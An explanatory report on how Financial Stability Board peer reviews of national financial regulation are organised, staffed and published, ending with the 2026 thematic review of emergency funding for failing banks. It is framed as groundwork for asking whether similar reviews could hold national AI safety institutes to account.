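# Financial Stability Board peer reviews, and whether such reviews would discipline national AI safety institutes

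## What is an FSB peer review?

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is the body through which finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators from the world's main economies coordinate their rules for the financial system. The G20 group of large economies set it up in April 2009. According to CoinGeek's *FSB annual report warns gaps in 'crypto' regulation*, its members include 71 institutions from 25 jurisdictions (countries, the European Union and territories such as Hong Kong). International organisations and the committees that write international financial standards also take part.

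In an FSB peer review, officials from some members examine other members' financial rules and supervision, and the review ends in a published report. According to the FSB's *Peer Reviews* page, it has run a regular programme of these reviews since 2010. Several governments now have AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models and advise on their risks. These institutes could conceivably use similar reviews to check each other's work.

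The FSB's members make decisions in the Plenary. The Standing Committee on Standards Implementation (the standards committee) manages the reviews and discusses each draft report. The Secretariat, the FSB's permanent staff in Basel, leads the drafting.

### Why did the members agree to it?

The FSB has no power to compel anyone. Its *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), an interim report on how far members have carried out the reforms they agreed, states at the very front that FSB decisions bind no member and create no legal rights or duties. An agreement in the Plenary therefore takes effect only to the extent that members later write it into their own rules.

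After 2008, governments had good reason to care whether others were willing to apply common standards. The collapse of a small number of large financial firms had quickly led to unemployment and business failures around the world, and governments had spent large amounts of public money on rescues. At the Pittsburgh summit in September 2009, the G20 leaders promised to raise standards together so that national authorities would apply them consistently. A country with strict rules still suffers when a badly supervised bank abroad fails. It can also lose business if financial firms move to wherever the authorities are more lenient, which regulators call regulatory arbitrage. Each government therefore had a reason to want to review what the others were doing, and to accept being reviewed in return. That last point is an inference, but it follows fairly directly from the reasons the FSB gives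 for common standards.

In the 2010 *FSB Framework for Strengthening Adherence to International Standards*, members committed to periodic reviews of how they implement international financial standards and the policies agreed within the FSB, and of how well those standards and policies work. Article 6.1 of the FSB's Charter, which sets out its mandate, also contains this commitment, alongside duties to pursue financial stability, keep the financial sector open and transparent, and implement international standards. The *Handbook for FSB Peer Reviews* (FSB, 2017), which sets the rules for the reviews, cites both documents and calls the reviews a condition of membership. A member that refused a review would break its commitment to the other members but would not break any law.

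### Country reviews and thematic reviews

A country review examines one or two policy topics in a single member jurisdiction. For example, the FSB's *Peer Review Reports* list includes a review, published in July 2020, of Germany's macroprudential policy, meaning the tools for containing risk in the financial system as a whole rather than in single firms.

A thematic review compares members on one policy topic. On 9 October 2026 the FSB published one on emergency public funding for failing banks. The Standard's *Global watchdog urges authorities to close gaps in emergency funding for failing banks* reported that the reviewers found fewer than half of the jurisdictions had arrangements that were clearly defined, large enough and quick to deploy. A thematic review can also cover a topic that has no international standard yet, and the reviewers can then recommend that someone write one, but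 they are not allowed to write it themselves.

Under the FSB's rules, a thematic review should cover every member unless the topic matters only to some and the standards committee approves a narrower scope. In practice, coverage varies more widely. The bank-funding review covered 19 jurisdictions, according to Dünya's *FSB'den 19 ülkeye uyarı*, a Turkish press report. An earlier review of rules for crypto-assets covered 37 because it included countries outside the FSB.

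A country review examines what the authorities have done about one or two topics, often ones on which the country's last Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) made recommendations. It does not repeat the work of the FSAP, in which the IMF and the World Bank examine a country's whole financial system, its current vulnerabilities and its compliance with international standards.

The Handbook gives the reviews four objectives:

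1. Members exchange information on their policies and hear from peers how well those policies work in practice.
2. Reviewers evaluate whether a member is keeping its commitments under Article 6.1.
3. The reviews should encourage a "race to the top", the reverse of countries competing for business by loosening their rules.
4. Reviewers assess whether the international standards themselves achieve what their designers intended.

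These are quite different jobs. The first suits a seminar among colleagues and the second an inspection, and a country that expects an inspection may be less forthcoming in a seminar. The fourth is the hardest, and the FSB concedes in the Handbook that reviewers' success will depend on the topic, the intensity of the review and how long a policy has been in force. In its thematic review of money market funds (funds that many investors treat almost like cash), the FSB took stock of the measures that members had adopted or planned. It deferred the question of whether those measures reduce the risk until separate work in 2026.

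### How does a review run?

The FSB's Handbook divides a review into five stages. The first, prioritisation, has no fixed length because the standards committee is always choosing the next countries and themes to review.

Preparation takes three to five months. The standards committee approves terms of reference setting out the review's objectives and scope, and its chair puts together a small team of experts from other members. The Secretariat drafts a questionnaire with the team's help. Country reviews use a standard questionnaire with extra questions on the chosen topics. Each thematic review needs a new one, and the FSB also posts a public call for comments on its website. The authorities under review have two months to answer the questionnaire.

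The next stage, consultation, takes two to four months. The team reviews the answers and asks the authorities follow-up questions. In a country review, it also makes a brief visit. The Secretariat then leads the writing of a draft, which is about 15 pages without annexes for a country review and up to about 25 for a thematic review. The authorities can correct factual errors and add comments. The draft must reach the standards committee at least two weeks before the committee discusses it.

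Evaluation, the stage at which peers are most involved, takes two to three months. Only a handful of experts has examined the country before this stage. The whole standards committee then debates the draft with a delegation from the reviewed country in the room, and the Secretariat revises the text to reflect the committee's consensus. The Plenary approves the result, also by consensus, and the FSB publishes it immediately.

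Follow-up is again open-ended. One to two years after a country review, the reviewed jurisdiction sends the standards committee a short note on its progress. If progress is slow, the Plenary can apply peer pressure in steps, which can include a letter from the FSB's chair.

The three timed stages add up to 7 to 12 months. Elsewhere in the Handbook, the FSB puts a country review at around 6 to 9 months and a thematic review at 9 to 12, so the minimum times differ slightly. A review is slow compared with a banking crisis, but much faster than the reforms it examines. The FSB projects that Basel III, the international package of bank capital and liquidity rules that followed the global financial crisis, will have taken nearly 20 years from its inception to full implementation.

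### Who picks the country and the topic?

The standards committee has a good deal of freedom in picking the countries, and submits its plan to the Plenary once a year. It considers known weaknesses in a country's implementation, major reforms on which the country could use feedback, and the date of the last FSAP. Members have committed to an FSAP every five years, and the FSB tries to place its own reviews in between. The committee also has to weigh what its members can afford, since they lend the reviewers and pay for them.

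For topics, the rules steer the committee towards G20 reforms that a country has carried out late, inconsistently or badly, and that nobody else is monitoring adequately. The FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* page has the current priority areas:

- Basel III
- measures for the financial institutions whose failure would shake the global system
- pay practices at financial firms
- derivatives that two parties trade directly instead of on an exchange ("over-the-counter" derivatives)
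- resolution, meaning the orderly handling of a failing bank without ordinary insolvency or a taxpayer bailout
- finance outside the banks, such as investment funds

When a theme belongs entirely to one standard-setting body that has a comparable review process, that body does the review instead of the FSB. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which wrote Basel III, has run such a programme since 2012, so whether a country has adopted the bank capital rules is generally covered in the Committee's reviews rather than in an FSB peer review.

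The reviewed country helps decide what the reviewers examine. The Secretariat drafts terms of reference with several possible topics and, under the FSB's rules, consults the country "to agree on the scope of the review". It also consults IMF staff to avoid overlap. If a topic lies outside the last FSAP, the standards committee should settle it with the country in advance "as necessary". The committee makes the final choice, so the country cannot formally veto a topic, but it takes part in the discussions from the start. The Handbook has no provision for publishing the topics that the committee dropped, so an outsider reading a finished report has little way to tell whether the topic was the country's weakest point or merely one it found acceptable.

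The topics chosen through this process do at least fit the written criteria. The FSB published five country reviews between 2019 and 2023. The reviews of Mexico and Indonesia covered over-the-counter derivatives, the United Kingdom's covered pay, South Africa's covered bank resolution and deposit insurance, and Germany's included non-bank finance. All of these are priority areas or overlap with one. Spain's review, published on 18 November 2025, is an exception because it covered the financial sector's resilience to cyberattacks, as the Hellenic Bank Association's *Καταπολέμηση οικονομικού εγκλήματος / Απάτη στα μέσα και συστήματα πληρωμών* noted.

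The scope of reviews has also narrowed over time, at least for some countries. The 2021 review covered one topic, while an older review of the United Kingdom in the FSB's *Peer Review Reports* list covered three: macroprudential policy, the supervision of individual firms, and the oversight of central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets.

### How often do reviews happen?

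Under its Handbook, the FSB expects to conduct around three country reviews and one or two thematic reviews a year, though it calls this schedule flexible. At that pace, country reviews would cover all FSB members in eight years, counting the European Union as one jurisdiction.

The actual numbers, from the FSB's list and from press and law-firm notices for the latest years, look like this:

| Year | Country reviews | Thematic reviews |
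|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 (Indonesia, Germany, Netherlands) | 1 (reliance on credit ratings) |
| 2019 | 0 | 2 (planning for bank resolution; the Legal Entity Identifier, a code that identifies firms) |
| 2020 | 3 (Mexico, South Africa, Germany) | 0 |
| 2021 | 2 (United Kingdom, Indonesia) | 0 |
| 2022 | 0 | 1 (out-of-court corporate debt workouts) |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 to mid-October 2026 | at least 1 (Spain) | at least 3 (money market funds, crypto-assets, emergency funding for failing banks) |

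For 2015 to 2018 the list has 7, 4, 6 and 3 documents, or 20 in total. These include questionnaires, terms of reference and editions of the Handbook as well as review reports, so the list contains at most 20 reviews for those four years. The plan would have produced 16 to 20. The FSB may have come close to its target, but probably fell somewhat short.

From 2019 to 2023, the FSB clearly fell short of its plan, which implied 15 country reviews and 5 to 10 thematic ones. It published five country reviews and three thematic ones. The only peer review item it published in 2023 was a call for public comments for the money market fund review. At one country review a year, a full cycle through 25 jurisdictions would take 25 years instead of eight.

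The pandemic can't fully explain why country reviews were rare, because there were none in 2019 and all five from 2019 to 2023 came out in 2020 and 2021. Thematic reviews have become more frequent since then. A&O Shearman's *FSB and IOSCO publish reports on implementation of global crypto-asset regulatory frameworks* (2025) covered the crypto-asset review in October 2025, and the review on emergency funding followed within a year. The counts from 2024 on are minimums, so country reviews may no longer be as rare as they were.

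Individual members can go many years without a review. The latest reviews of Mexico and South Africa were in March 2020, Germany's was in July 2020, and those of the United Kingdom and Indonesia were in 2021. The latest review of the United States is more than twelve years old, since it appears below the January 2014 edition of the Handbook in a list that runs from newest to oldest, and there seems to have been no later one. It covered the oversight of risk to the whole financial system, the supervision of market infrastructure such as payment and clearing systems, and insurance supervision. On an eight-year cycle, the next US review was due around 2021. Starling Insights listed reviews of China and Türkiye among the FSB's plans for 2026, and no report on China seems to have come out so far.

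Thematic reviews cover even members whose country reviews are overdue. Dünya reported, for example, that the United States was one of only four jurisdictions that fully met the standard in the October 2026 review of emergency funding, along with the United Kingdom, Japan and Hong Kong. But a thematic review uses one team to examine many jurisdictions on a single subject, and can't replace a visit to Washington to ask how American supervision works.

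The standards committee first wrote the Handbook, which sets the rules for peer reviews, in December 2009. The FSB records revisions in 2011, 2014, 2015 and 2017, and none seems to have followed the March 2017 edition. There is now some pressure to revise it again. In 2025, at the request of South Africa's G20 presidency, the FSB began a strategic review of how it monitors reforms, led by its former chair Randal Quarles. In its annual report, the FSB (2026) made a better monitoring framework a key priority. Quarles's group published its findings in mid-October 2026. According to Portfolio's *Figyelmeztetést adtak ki a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2026), which drew on Reuters, the group blamed slow reform mostly on differences between countries in law, market structure and political capacity, but also faulted the FSB's processes for not always taking those differences into account.

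## Who carries out the reviews, and what can they see?

Whether a review takes proper account of a country's circumstances depends largely on who the reviewers are and what evidence they get.

### Who sits on the team?

Under the FSB's Handbook, a country review team generally has three to five members and a thematic team typically has seven or eight, counting the team leader but not the Secretariat. Thematic teams need more people because they analyse answers from the whole membership.

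The review team's leader sits on the Plenary or holds a post of similar seniority, and conducts the policy discussions with the country's authorities. The country names a senior official as the leader's counterpart, also from the Plenary if possible, so one central bank deputy governor could easily end up questioning another.

The Secretariat asks members to nominate volunteers with the expertise the review needs, and the chair of the standards committee chooses the team from among them. The chair looks for relevant expertise, independent judgement and the ability to deliver good work on time, and tries to balance the world's regions. The international bodies that belong to the FSB can also supply experts. The FSB expects every member to contribute people regularly, as far as its resources allow.

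The Secretariat supports the team and keeps reviews consistent with one another. Outsiders play almost no part. The standards committee has agreed that consultants are generally unsuitable for country reviews, though it may occasionally hire them for thematic ones. The FSB has no independent funding, so each expert's home authority covers their costs, including travel.

Two recent reports give some idea of how closely the FSB follows these rules. The FSB's *Peer Review of Spain* (2025) and *Peer Review of the Netherlands* (2025) came out three days apart, and both examine how well the country's financial sector can withstand cyberattacks. The same four people reviewed both countries. Jane Magill of the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers, chaired the team, and the others came from the Banque de France, the Reserve Bank of India and Türkiye's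 banking regulator. A second APRA official and three members of the Secretariat supported them.

The team of four is within the size limits and has a good regional spread, and there are no consultants on the list. The list doesn't give job titles, so readers can't use it to check whether the leader was senior enough. The team advised Spain's securities regulator to draw up a plan for regular on-site inspections. That may well be good advice, but all four reviewers came from central banks or authorities that supervise banks, and none came from a securities regulator.

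The two forewords and the Handbook differ slightly on who writes the reports. In the forewords, the FSB says the team prepared the draft with support and contributions from the Secretariat. Under the Handbook, the Secretariat leads the drafting. An outsider can't tell how much each of them wrote, which would be useful to know because the Secretariat has no country of its own to protect.

### How much work goes into a review?

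The FSB tells members of a country team to set aside the equivalent of five to six weeks of full-time work. With three to five experts on a team, a country review therefore takes 15 to 30 person-weeks. A team of four, like the one that reviewed Spain, would need 20 to 24.

Thematic reviews take six to eight weeks per person. With seven or eight people, that comes to between 42 and 64 person-weeks.

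These totals exclude the Secretariat's work, the experts' travel and administration, and the hours that officials from all the other members spend reading drafts. Even so, the totals are small. If the FSB kept to its plan of three country reviews and one or two thematic reviews a year, the experts' work would total 87 to 218 person-weeks, or roughly two to five full-time jobs shared among 25 jurisdictions. The Secretariat can't add much more, since it has only 40 staff for everything the FSB does.

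For one or two topics, 15 to 30 person-weeks should be enough to read the relevant laws and guidance, read the country's written answers and question its officials about them. It is probably not enough to check how the country's supervisors treated particular banks, even if the team had the right to. Pairing similar countries may save time. Spain and the Netherlands both apply the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a law on how financial firms must prepare for cyberattacks and computer failures, so the team had to learn it only once.

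### Are the reviewers independent?

Each reviewer comes from an authority that other members have reviewed or will review. The FSB publishes the timetable in FSB's *Leading by Example*, a page on how members are keeping their commitments. For the home countries of the four people who reviewed Spain and the Netherlands, it looks like this:

| Reviewer's home country | First review | Second review |
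|---|---|---|
| Australia | September 2011 | 2027 or later |
| France | July 2017 | report published December 2024 |
| India | August 2016 | launch scheduled for 2026 |
| Türkiye | November 2015 | launch scheduled for 2025 |

Three of the four reviewers worked for authorities whose own second review was still to come or was just starting. The FSB had published France's second review less than a year earlier. None of this breaks the rules. Independence of judgement is one of the criteria for choosing reviewers, but the Handbook has no conflict-of-interest rule. It doesn't prevent an official from joining a team shortly before a review of their own country, or two countries from supplying reviewers for each other.

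This could make reviewers lenient. If an official from country A writes a harsh finding about country B, B may later have an expert on the team that reviews A, or a delegate in the committee that debates A's report. If both sides expect this, each has a reason to be gentle, even if they never discuss it. The official's employer also nominated them, is paying for the work and will have a say in their next promotion, so the official can't easily ignore its interest in a gentle report. Some weaknesses are also common, and an official whose own authority never rehearses for a crisis may not want to emphasize the same failing abroad.

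This effect may not be very strong, because a reviewer may well have changed jobs before any retaliation arrives. Eleven members have now had two country reviews, and by the dates in the FSB's timetable the gap between them averaged a little over nine years, ranging from about six years for Germany to more than fourteen for Spain. The pace has picked up, however. The timetable lists six country reports between January 2024 and November 2025 (Italy, Switzerland, Brazil, France, Spain and the Netherlands), although press notices alone would confirm only one. The same officials also meet in other international committees, where they can return a favour much sooner.

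Reviewers also have a reason to be strict, because trouble in a badly supervised country can spread to their own. The risk is greatest between close neighbours, who may be the most reluctant to offend each other.

The best argument for using peers is that they are hard to mislead. A practising bank supervisor can recognise when an authority has described its powers but not how it uses them, and knows what to ask next. An academic or consultant could be more independent but miss the omission.

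The two cyber reviews offer some evidence that expertise helps reviewers. In the Netherlands, the team found that the authorities and the industry pooled a lot of intelligence on cyber threats, had a standing crisis structure, and ran exercises with it. In Spain, each authority gathered its own intelligence and shared little of it with firms. The team recommended written crisis procedures, drills, and a single picture of the threats to the whole sector. A reviewer who hadn't just examined the Dutch arrangements might have thought Spain's were adequate.

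But some of the advice to the two countries is nearly identical. The team told both to consider analysing the registers that DORA requires, which record financial firms' contracts with outside technology suppliers, and to look for suppliers on which too many firms depend. It also suggested that both central banks help smaller firms prepare for cyber-resilience testing. The two countries may have had the same gaps, which would be plausible under the same EU law, or a team with limited time may have reused its own work.

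The arguments about leniency and expertise can both be right, because a reviewer may understand a problem well and still describe it gently. One could look for leniency by comparing reviewers whose own countries were about to be reviewed with reviewers whose countries had just been reviewed. But eleven second-round reports, each on a different country and often on a different topic, would be far too few to settle the question.

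### What does the country have to hand over?

The main source of evidence is the questionnaire. Under the FSB's rules, a country review's questionnaire covers the country's regulatory framework and financial system, what the authorities have done about earlier FSAP and peer review recommendations, and the topics chosen for the review. The standards committee has to approve the questionnaire.

The review therefore begins with the country's own account of itself. The team can ask for material to support that account, such as data, laws, regulations, supervisors' guidance to firms, and any assessments the authorities have made of their own work. The country should also supply its latest FSAP reports if it hasn't published them, the supporting documents, and the IMF's most recent "Article IV" report, from the Fund's regular check on each member's economy.

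The team also consults the people at the IMF and World Bank who carried out the FSAP, or the IMF staff who follow the country. This is probably the most useful check on the country's answers, since these people have studied its financial system in much more depth and don't work for its government. Their knowledge will be more current in some reviews than in others. The FSB's timetable dates Spain's latest completed FSAP to October 2017, eight years before the country's peer review came out, although the IMF and World Bank planned to finish a new one in 2024.

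The team may also use sources such as market information, academic work and assessments by other international bodies. Outsiders can contribute more regularly to thematic reviews, for which the FSB publicly calls for comments and sometimes sends firms a separate questionnaire. For the 2026 review of emergency funding for failing banks, the FSB sent a questionnaire to member authorities and asked financial institutions, industry and consumer bodies, academics and others for their views by 31 March, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB seeks views on public sector backstop funding mechanisms in bank resolution*. This allows a bank or consumer group to dispute its government's account in writing.

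Country reviews do not normally include a public request for comments, so critics depend more on the review team to seek them out.

### What happens on the visit?

In a country review, the team visits the country mainly to meet the authorities. The FSB lets the team meet banks and other market participants during the visit only if the reviewed country agrees.

This matters because banks know things about their supervisors that the supervisors may leave out of a questionnaire, such as how often inspectors come, whether they understand the business and what happens when a bank ignores a warning. Banks aren't ideal witnesses, because they may complain about a supervisor for doing its job, or keep quiet because they will have to deal with it again. A team would still want to hear from them, and a country with something to hide has a reason to refuse.

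The consent rule may be less of an obstacle than it looks, because the Handbook separately allows teams to meet with the private sector "whenever appropriate" during a review, without requiring the country's agreement. If the country didn't want banks included in the visit, a team could presumably arrange a video call with a few of them, though this would be awkward to do to a fellow member that had just refused.

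In the forewords to its reports on Spain and the Netherlands, the FSB says it based the analysis on the questionnaire answers, and that the review also benefited from dialogue with the authorities and discussion in the standards committee. It mentions no visit or meetings with firms in either foreword. The dialogue could have included a visit, but the forewords suggest that the reviewers relied mainly on the written answers, as the rules would lead one to expect.

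Both countries had also volunteered for a review in 2025, according to the FSB. They were presumably willing to cooperate, so the team may have had better access there than a reluctant country would give.

### What about confidential information?

Some of the most useful evidence about financial supervision is secret. The FSB allows only team members and designated Secretariat staff to see confidential information, under a confidentiality agreement. They may not disclose it or use it for private advantage, even after the review ends. Secretariat staff already have a duty of confidentiality under a code of conduct at the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Secretariat.

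The FSB provides a model agreement for sharing data about individual firms, and its terms can vary from review to review. For example, some securities regulators may want extra wording to cover later demands for the information, whether for enforcement or through another legal route.

If a review needs confidential data on firms, the national authority collects the data and passes it on. It names the firms only if the review can't achieve its objectives otherwise. The transfer has to comply with national law, and in some countries the authority may first need the firms' consent.

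The Handbook doesn't explain why the data takes this route, but the reasons are fairly clear. The FSB has no legal authority over banks, so a bank could refuse a direct request for data, or might break the law by answering it. National supervisors have that authority, but secrecy laws usually restrict what they can give to foreign officials.

The drawback is that the reviewed authority controls what evidence the reviewers receive. This may not matter much in a thematic review of how banks behave, since the banks are the subject. But a country review often examines the supervisor itself, so the reviewers depend on the supervisor for evidence about its own performance and may not know what it left out.

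Members of the standards committee and the Plenary have to approve the report, but they can't see the confidential evidence behind it unless they served on the team. If the country's delegation disputes a finding based on that evidence, the rest of the committee has to decide whether to trust the team or the delegation. A finding based on a published law is much easier to defend. This could push teams towards findings about laws and procedures, but that is a guess based on the confidentiality rules, and there is no record of the committee's debates to test it against.

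### What can't the reviewers do?

The FSB gives its review teams no power to compel anyone to answer questions, produce documents or attend interviews. A member undergoing a review agrees to work with the team "in a collaborative and timely fashion" and to make relevant documents available as necessary, but the Handbook sets out no procedure for a country that breaks this promise. The Plenary can take steps against members that are slow to implement recommendations, but that stage comes much later.

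The Handbook also makes no provision for teams to routinely read supervisory files. These are the records a supervisor keeps on an individual bank, such as inspection reports, internal ratings and letters asking the bank to fix problems. A country could choose to show a team some of them under a confidentiality agreement. By contrast, some peer reviews in other fields do involve reading individual case files.

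A supervisor might warn a bank three times about the same risk and do nothing when the bank ignores it. In answer to the questionnaire, the supervisor would truthfully say that it can order banks to correct their weaknesses, and it would enclose the law and its inspection manual, both excellent. An experienced reviewer might ask how often the supervisor has used the power and get a truthful total. But the reviewer would learn of the three warnings only from the file on that bank.

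An FSB team can therefore learn much about how a system is set up from documents and interviews, including which authority is responsible for what, whether the rules exist, whether there are enough specialists and whether anyone has planned inspections. The findings on Spain are mostly of this kind. The team noted that firms had to report cyber incidents to each authority separately and recommended a single channel. It also advised the insurance supervisor to find more flexible ways of recruiting technical experts. A team would struggle, with the access that the Handbook provides, to find out whether Spanish inspectors actually notice weak cyber defences when they visit a bank.

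The report on Spain may reflect the same limit. The FSB wrote that there "do not appear to be pre-defined playbooks" for coordination at national level in a crisis. The cautious wording could be politeness, or it could mean that the reviewers asked for such a document, did not receive one, and had no means of searching for it.

### Which parts of a report has nobody checked?

A country report has an annex on the country's progress with G20 reforms outside the review. The country fills in the annex itself, and under the FSB's rules the review team doesn't evaluate it. The FSB includes it for transparency and completeness.

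Material from the annex can also appear in the main text, where readers could easily mistake it for a finding of the review. In its introduction to the report on Spain, the FSB says that Spain has implemented the reforms that the FSB monitors, apart from minimum "haircuts" for certain transactions (the smallest discount that a lender must apply when valuing securities offered as collateral), and refers readers to the annex for an overview. In the equivalent passage on the Netherlands, it says that the only outstanding reforms are those that depend on EU legislation. Both statements appear to rest on what the countries reported about themselves.

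The annexes may be accurate, since a false claim about a published law would be easy to expose. But anyone who wants to know what the peers examined should rely on the chapters on the chosen topic. It is also unclear how current the annexes are, because in both reports the contents page dates their information to November 2024 and the introduction dates it to July 2025.

### How have the rules changed?

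The Handbook has become more generous about access since the FSB's edition of December 2011. The biggest changes came in the FSB's edition of January 2014, and the edition of March 2017, which the 2025 reports cite, added a few more. For country reviews, the main differences in staffing and access are these:

| | December 2011 | January 2014 | March 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team size | 4 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
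| Reviewers' role | act in a personal capacity | act in a personal capacity | must not pre-judge the outcome on the basis of their own institution's positions |
| Visit | not normally; possible at the country's request | brief visit is standard | brief visit is standard |
| Market meetings on the visit | no specific rule | with the country's consent | with the country's consent |
| Who drafts the questionnaire | Secretariat, normally before the team exists | Secretariat with the team | Secretariat with the team |
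| Senior counterpart for the team leader | no rule | yes | yes |
| Laws, guidance and self-assessments | if the team asks | if the team asks | part of what the country should supply |
| Model agreement for data on firms | no | no | yes |

The FSB also revised the Handbook in February 2015, so some of the changes in the last column may date from then.

The visit was the most important gain, because before 2014 a country could keep foreign officials out of its offices by not inviting them. Letting the experts help with the questionnaire was also useful, because they know which questions are hard to dodge. Under the 2011 rules, they normally joined after the Secretariat had written it.

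The estimate of the experts' workload was five to six weeks in 2011, when there was normally no visit, and oddly it was still five to six weeks in 2014 and 2017. Either the visits are so short that they make little difference to the workload, or nobody updated the figure. If nobody updated it, 15 to 30 person-weeks is probably an underestimate.

The change in the reviewers' role is harder to judge. In 2014 the FSB still wrote that team members would act in a personal capacity "to ensure their independence and objectivity". On paper this was a stronger safeguard, since a person acting in a personal capacity shouldn't take instructions from their employer. By 2017 the FSB had dropped the phrase. Under the newer rule, reviewers should give a technical and objective assessment and not let their own institution's policies decide the result. This is a sensible precaution against reviewers who think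 every country should do things the way their own does, but it doesn't deal with reviewers who go easy on a country that may soon be reviewing theirs.

The old wording may never have meant much in practice. Under all three editions, the expert's costs were paid by their employer, the home authority, which made it hard for the expert to act in a purely personal capacity. The FSB says only that the revisions since 2014 respond to suggestions from members of the standards committee, and does not explain why it dropped the phrase.

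## How candid are the published reports?

However independent the reviewers are, the reviewed country, the standards committee and the Plenary can all change the report before the FSB publishes it.

### Who can change the draft?

The reviewed country gets the draft first, to correct errors and add comments. Under the FSB's Handbook, the country's authorities should keep their comments short and focus on major disagreements with the review team. In a thematic review, every participating jurisdiction can correct errors, but the FSB invites comments on the analysis only from those the draft specifically mentions.

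When the standards committee debates the draft, the reviewed country can attend even if it has no seat on the committee, and it can bring more people than a member normally would. Before the debate starts, it comments on the report and explains how it plans to respond to the recommendations. If it promises to fix a problem, the other members probably find it harder to press the delegation, although the promise itself is worth having.

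The committee and then the Plenary approve the text by consensus, which doesn't require unanimity. Members should consider all views and look for compromises, but under the Handbook "no single jurisdiction can block a decision supported by a clear majority", so Brazil, for example, couldn't veto a report on Brazil. The Handbook doesn't define a clear majority, and it has no rule for cases where six or seven countries object together.

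A country that fails to get a finding changed can have its own view included in the report. This is probably the best protection for frank findings, because the committee can keep the finding and print the objection beside it instead of bargaining until nobody objects. But it only helps if the country is willing to disagree in public. A country that would rather not draw attention to a problem will do better to ask for milder wording at the draft stage.

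### What can a country have removed?

Officially, a country can ask the FSB to delete only highly market-sensitive information, such as details of weaknesses in its banking system or confidential material about a firm. The Handbook doesn't allow deletions of information that is already public or merely politically awkward. The Plenary decides on each request, on the advice of the standards committee's chair. Because publication follows immediately, a government can't hold the report back until after an election.

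These limits are fairly strict but leave some room for interpretation. Weaknesses in a banking system are a broad category, which might well include a serious finding from a review of bank supervision. Much depends on how narrowly the standards committee draws the criteria.

A bigger gap is that the limits apply only to requests about the finished report. If committee members agree during their debate to tone down a paragraph, that counts as a revision, and the Handbook places no limit on revisions. It also has no provision for publishing drafts, so readers can't see what changed.

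### Do the drafting rules encourage frankness?

The review team should rank its recommendations by priority, set deadlines where possible, and list all its sources of information. Where appropriate, it should also distinguish between a country that has fallen behind because it lacks staff or needs a new law and one that is unwilling to act. Calling a fellow member unwilling would be about as frank as an official report gets.

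Other rules soften the text. The standard format describes the country's recent accomplishments as well as the areas where it lags. In thematic reports, the team concentrates on weaknesses that several jurisdictions share. The Handbook allows a separate section on weaknesses unique to particular jurisdictions but doesn't require one, so a country with an unusual problem may not be mentioned.

Under the Handbook, reviewers should evaluate a country's progress and recommend improvements, but not "assign assessment grades". The FSB's reason is that the IMF and World Bank already have well-developed ways of grading countries, in the detailed assessments behind their reports on whether countries observe international standards.

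On balance, the rules protect a finding quite well once it is in the final text, but they do much less to make sure that it gets there. The most recent thematic review is nothing like the politely worded list of real shortcomings, with no rankings, that one would expect from the Handbook alone.

### What did the review of emergency public funding find?

When a large bank fails, the authorities can make its shareholders and creditors absorb the losses, but the bank still needs cash to pay depositors who want their money back. A "public sector backstop" is an arrangement for the public sector to lend that cash temporarily, if nobody else will, while the authorities sell the bank or wind it down.

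Under its terms of reference, the FSB's *Thematic Peer Review on Public Sector Backstop Funding Mechanisms* (2026) was to evaluate members' progress and their adherence to FSB policies. Those policies were the relevant part of the Key Attributes, the international standard for bank resolution, and a set of guiding principles on temporary funding. The review would also examine whether each country had designed its backstop to remain temporary and a last resort, and how countries limited taxpayer losses and moral hazard, the temptation for banks to take more risk because they expect help. Soledad Núñez, deputy governor of the Bank of Spain, chaired the team.

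The main finding, that fewer than half of the jurisdictions had adequate arrangements, is critical but names nobody. The reviewers went further and gave each jurisdiction an overall rating. Jabarpos.id's *Siaga Krisis Perbankan Global Indonesia Masuk Daftar Merah*, an Indonesian article that cites the Financial Times, and the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala's *डूबते बैंकों को बचाने की व्यवस्था कैसी?* give the same four groups:

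| Rating | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Compliant | Hong Kong, Japan, United Kingdom, United States |
| Largely compliant | Canada, Mexico, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea |
| Materially non-compliant | Australia, Brazil, China, the EU's banking union, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, Türkiye |
| Non-compliant | Argentina, India |

The top two rows contain 9 of the 19 jurisdictions, which may be where "fewer than half" comes from.

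The review's 19 entries cover 24 of the FSB's 25 member jurisdictions, and only Russia has no rating. The EU, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain share one entry because the five countries belong to the banking union, the EU's shared system for supervising and resolving banks.

The reviewers also rated each jurisdiction on separate criteria, and these ratings are more informative. According to Realtid's Swedish report *EU:s krisfond får underbetyg*, the banking union got top marks for protecting taxpayers and limiting moral hazard, and could pay money out quickly. Its problem was the size of its common fund for resolving banks, which has about €81 billion and no prepared route to public money beyond that. The fund could try to borrow from investors, but it would have no credit rating and would be issuing bonds only in the middle of a crisis. The reviewers concluded that nobody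 could count on it to raise enough money fast enough.

Realtid pointed out that the Nordic bank Nordea alone has a balance sheet nearly nine times as large as the fund. This exaggerates the problem, because a failing bank doesn't need to replace everything on its balance sheet. Credit Suisse is a better comparison. In 2023, the Swiss central bank provided CHF 168 billion in emergency liquidity and loan facilities for it, roughly twice what the European fund holds, so the reviewers' criticism still seems right.

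Türkiye, by contrast, failed on every criterion but has the same overall rating as the banking union. Anyone who saw only the overall ratings would think the two had similar problems.

The reviewers were also specific about China. They found that neither its deposit insurance fund nor its financial stability fund had reached its target size, according to *FSB评估全球银行危机处置机制 多地获“重大不合规”评级* (2026), from the Chinese financial news outlet Caixin. The central bank also hadn't finished the practical arrangements for lending to the deposit insurance fund. The Handbook gives information about weaknesses in a banking system as an example of what a country may ask to have deleted, but the FSB still published these findings.

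The reviewers gave credit only for mechanisms already in law. The euro countries had negotiated a credit line of up to €68 billion for the common fund, but it didn't count because Italy had never ratified it. Nor did Switzerland's permanent backstop, which was still before parliament. The FSB had been more lenient in its review of money market funds, where it also took planned measures into account. How harsh a review is depends a good deal on whether planned measures count, and few readers of the ratings will notice this choice.

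Some risks didn't affect the ratings. Realtid reported, for example, that the reviewers warned about banks with large flows in foreign currencies, which their home central bank can't print, but didn't lower any country's rating for it. A country with the top rating could therefore still have banks exposed to this risk.

### Doesn't the FSB forbid grades?

In February 2026, the FSB described the review as consistent with the Handbook. Eight months later, it published a report that used four labels running from "compliant" to "non-compliant", which the Handbook appears to rule out.

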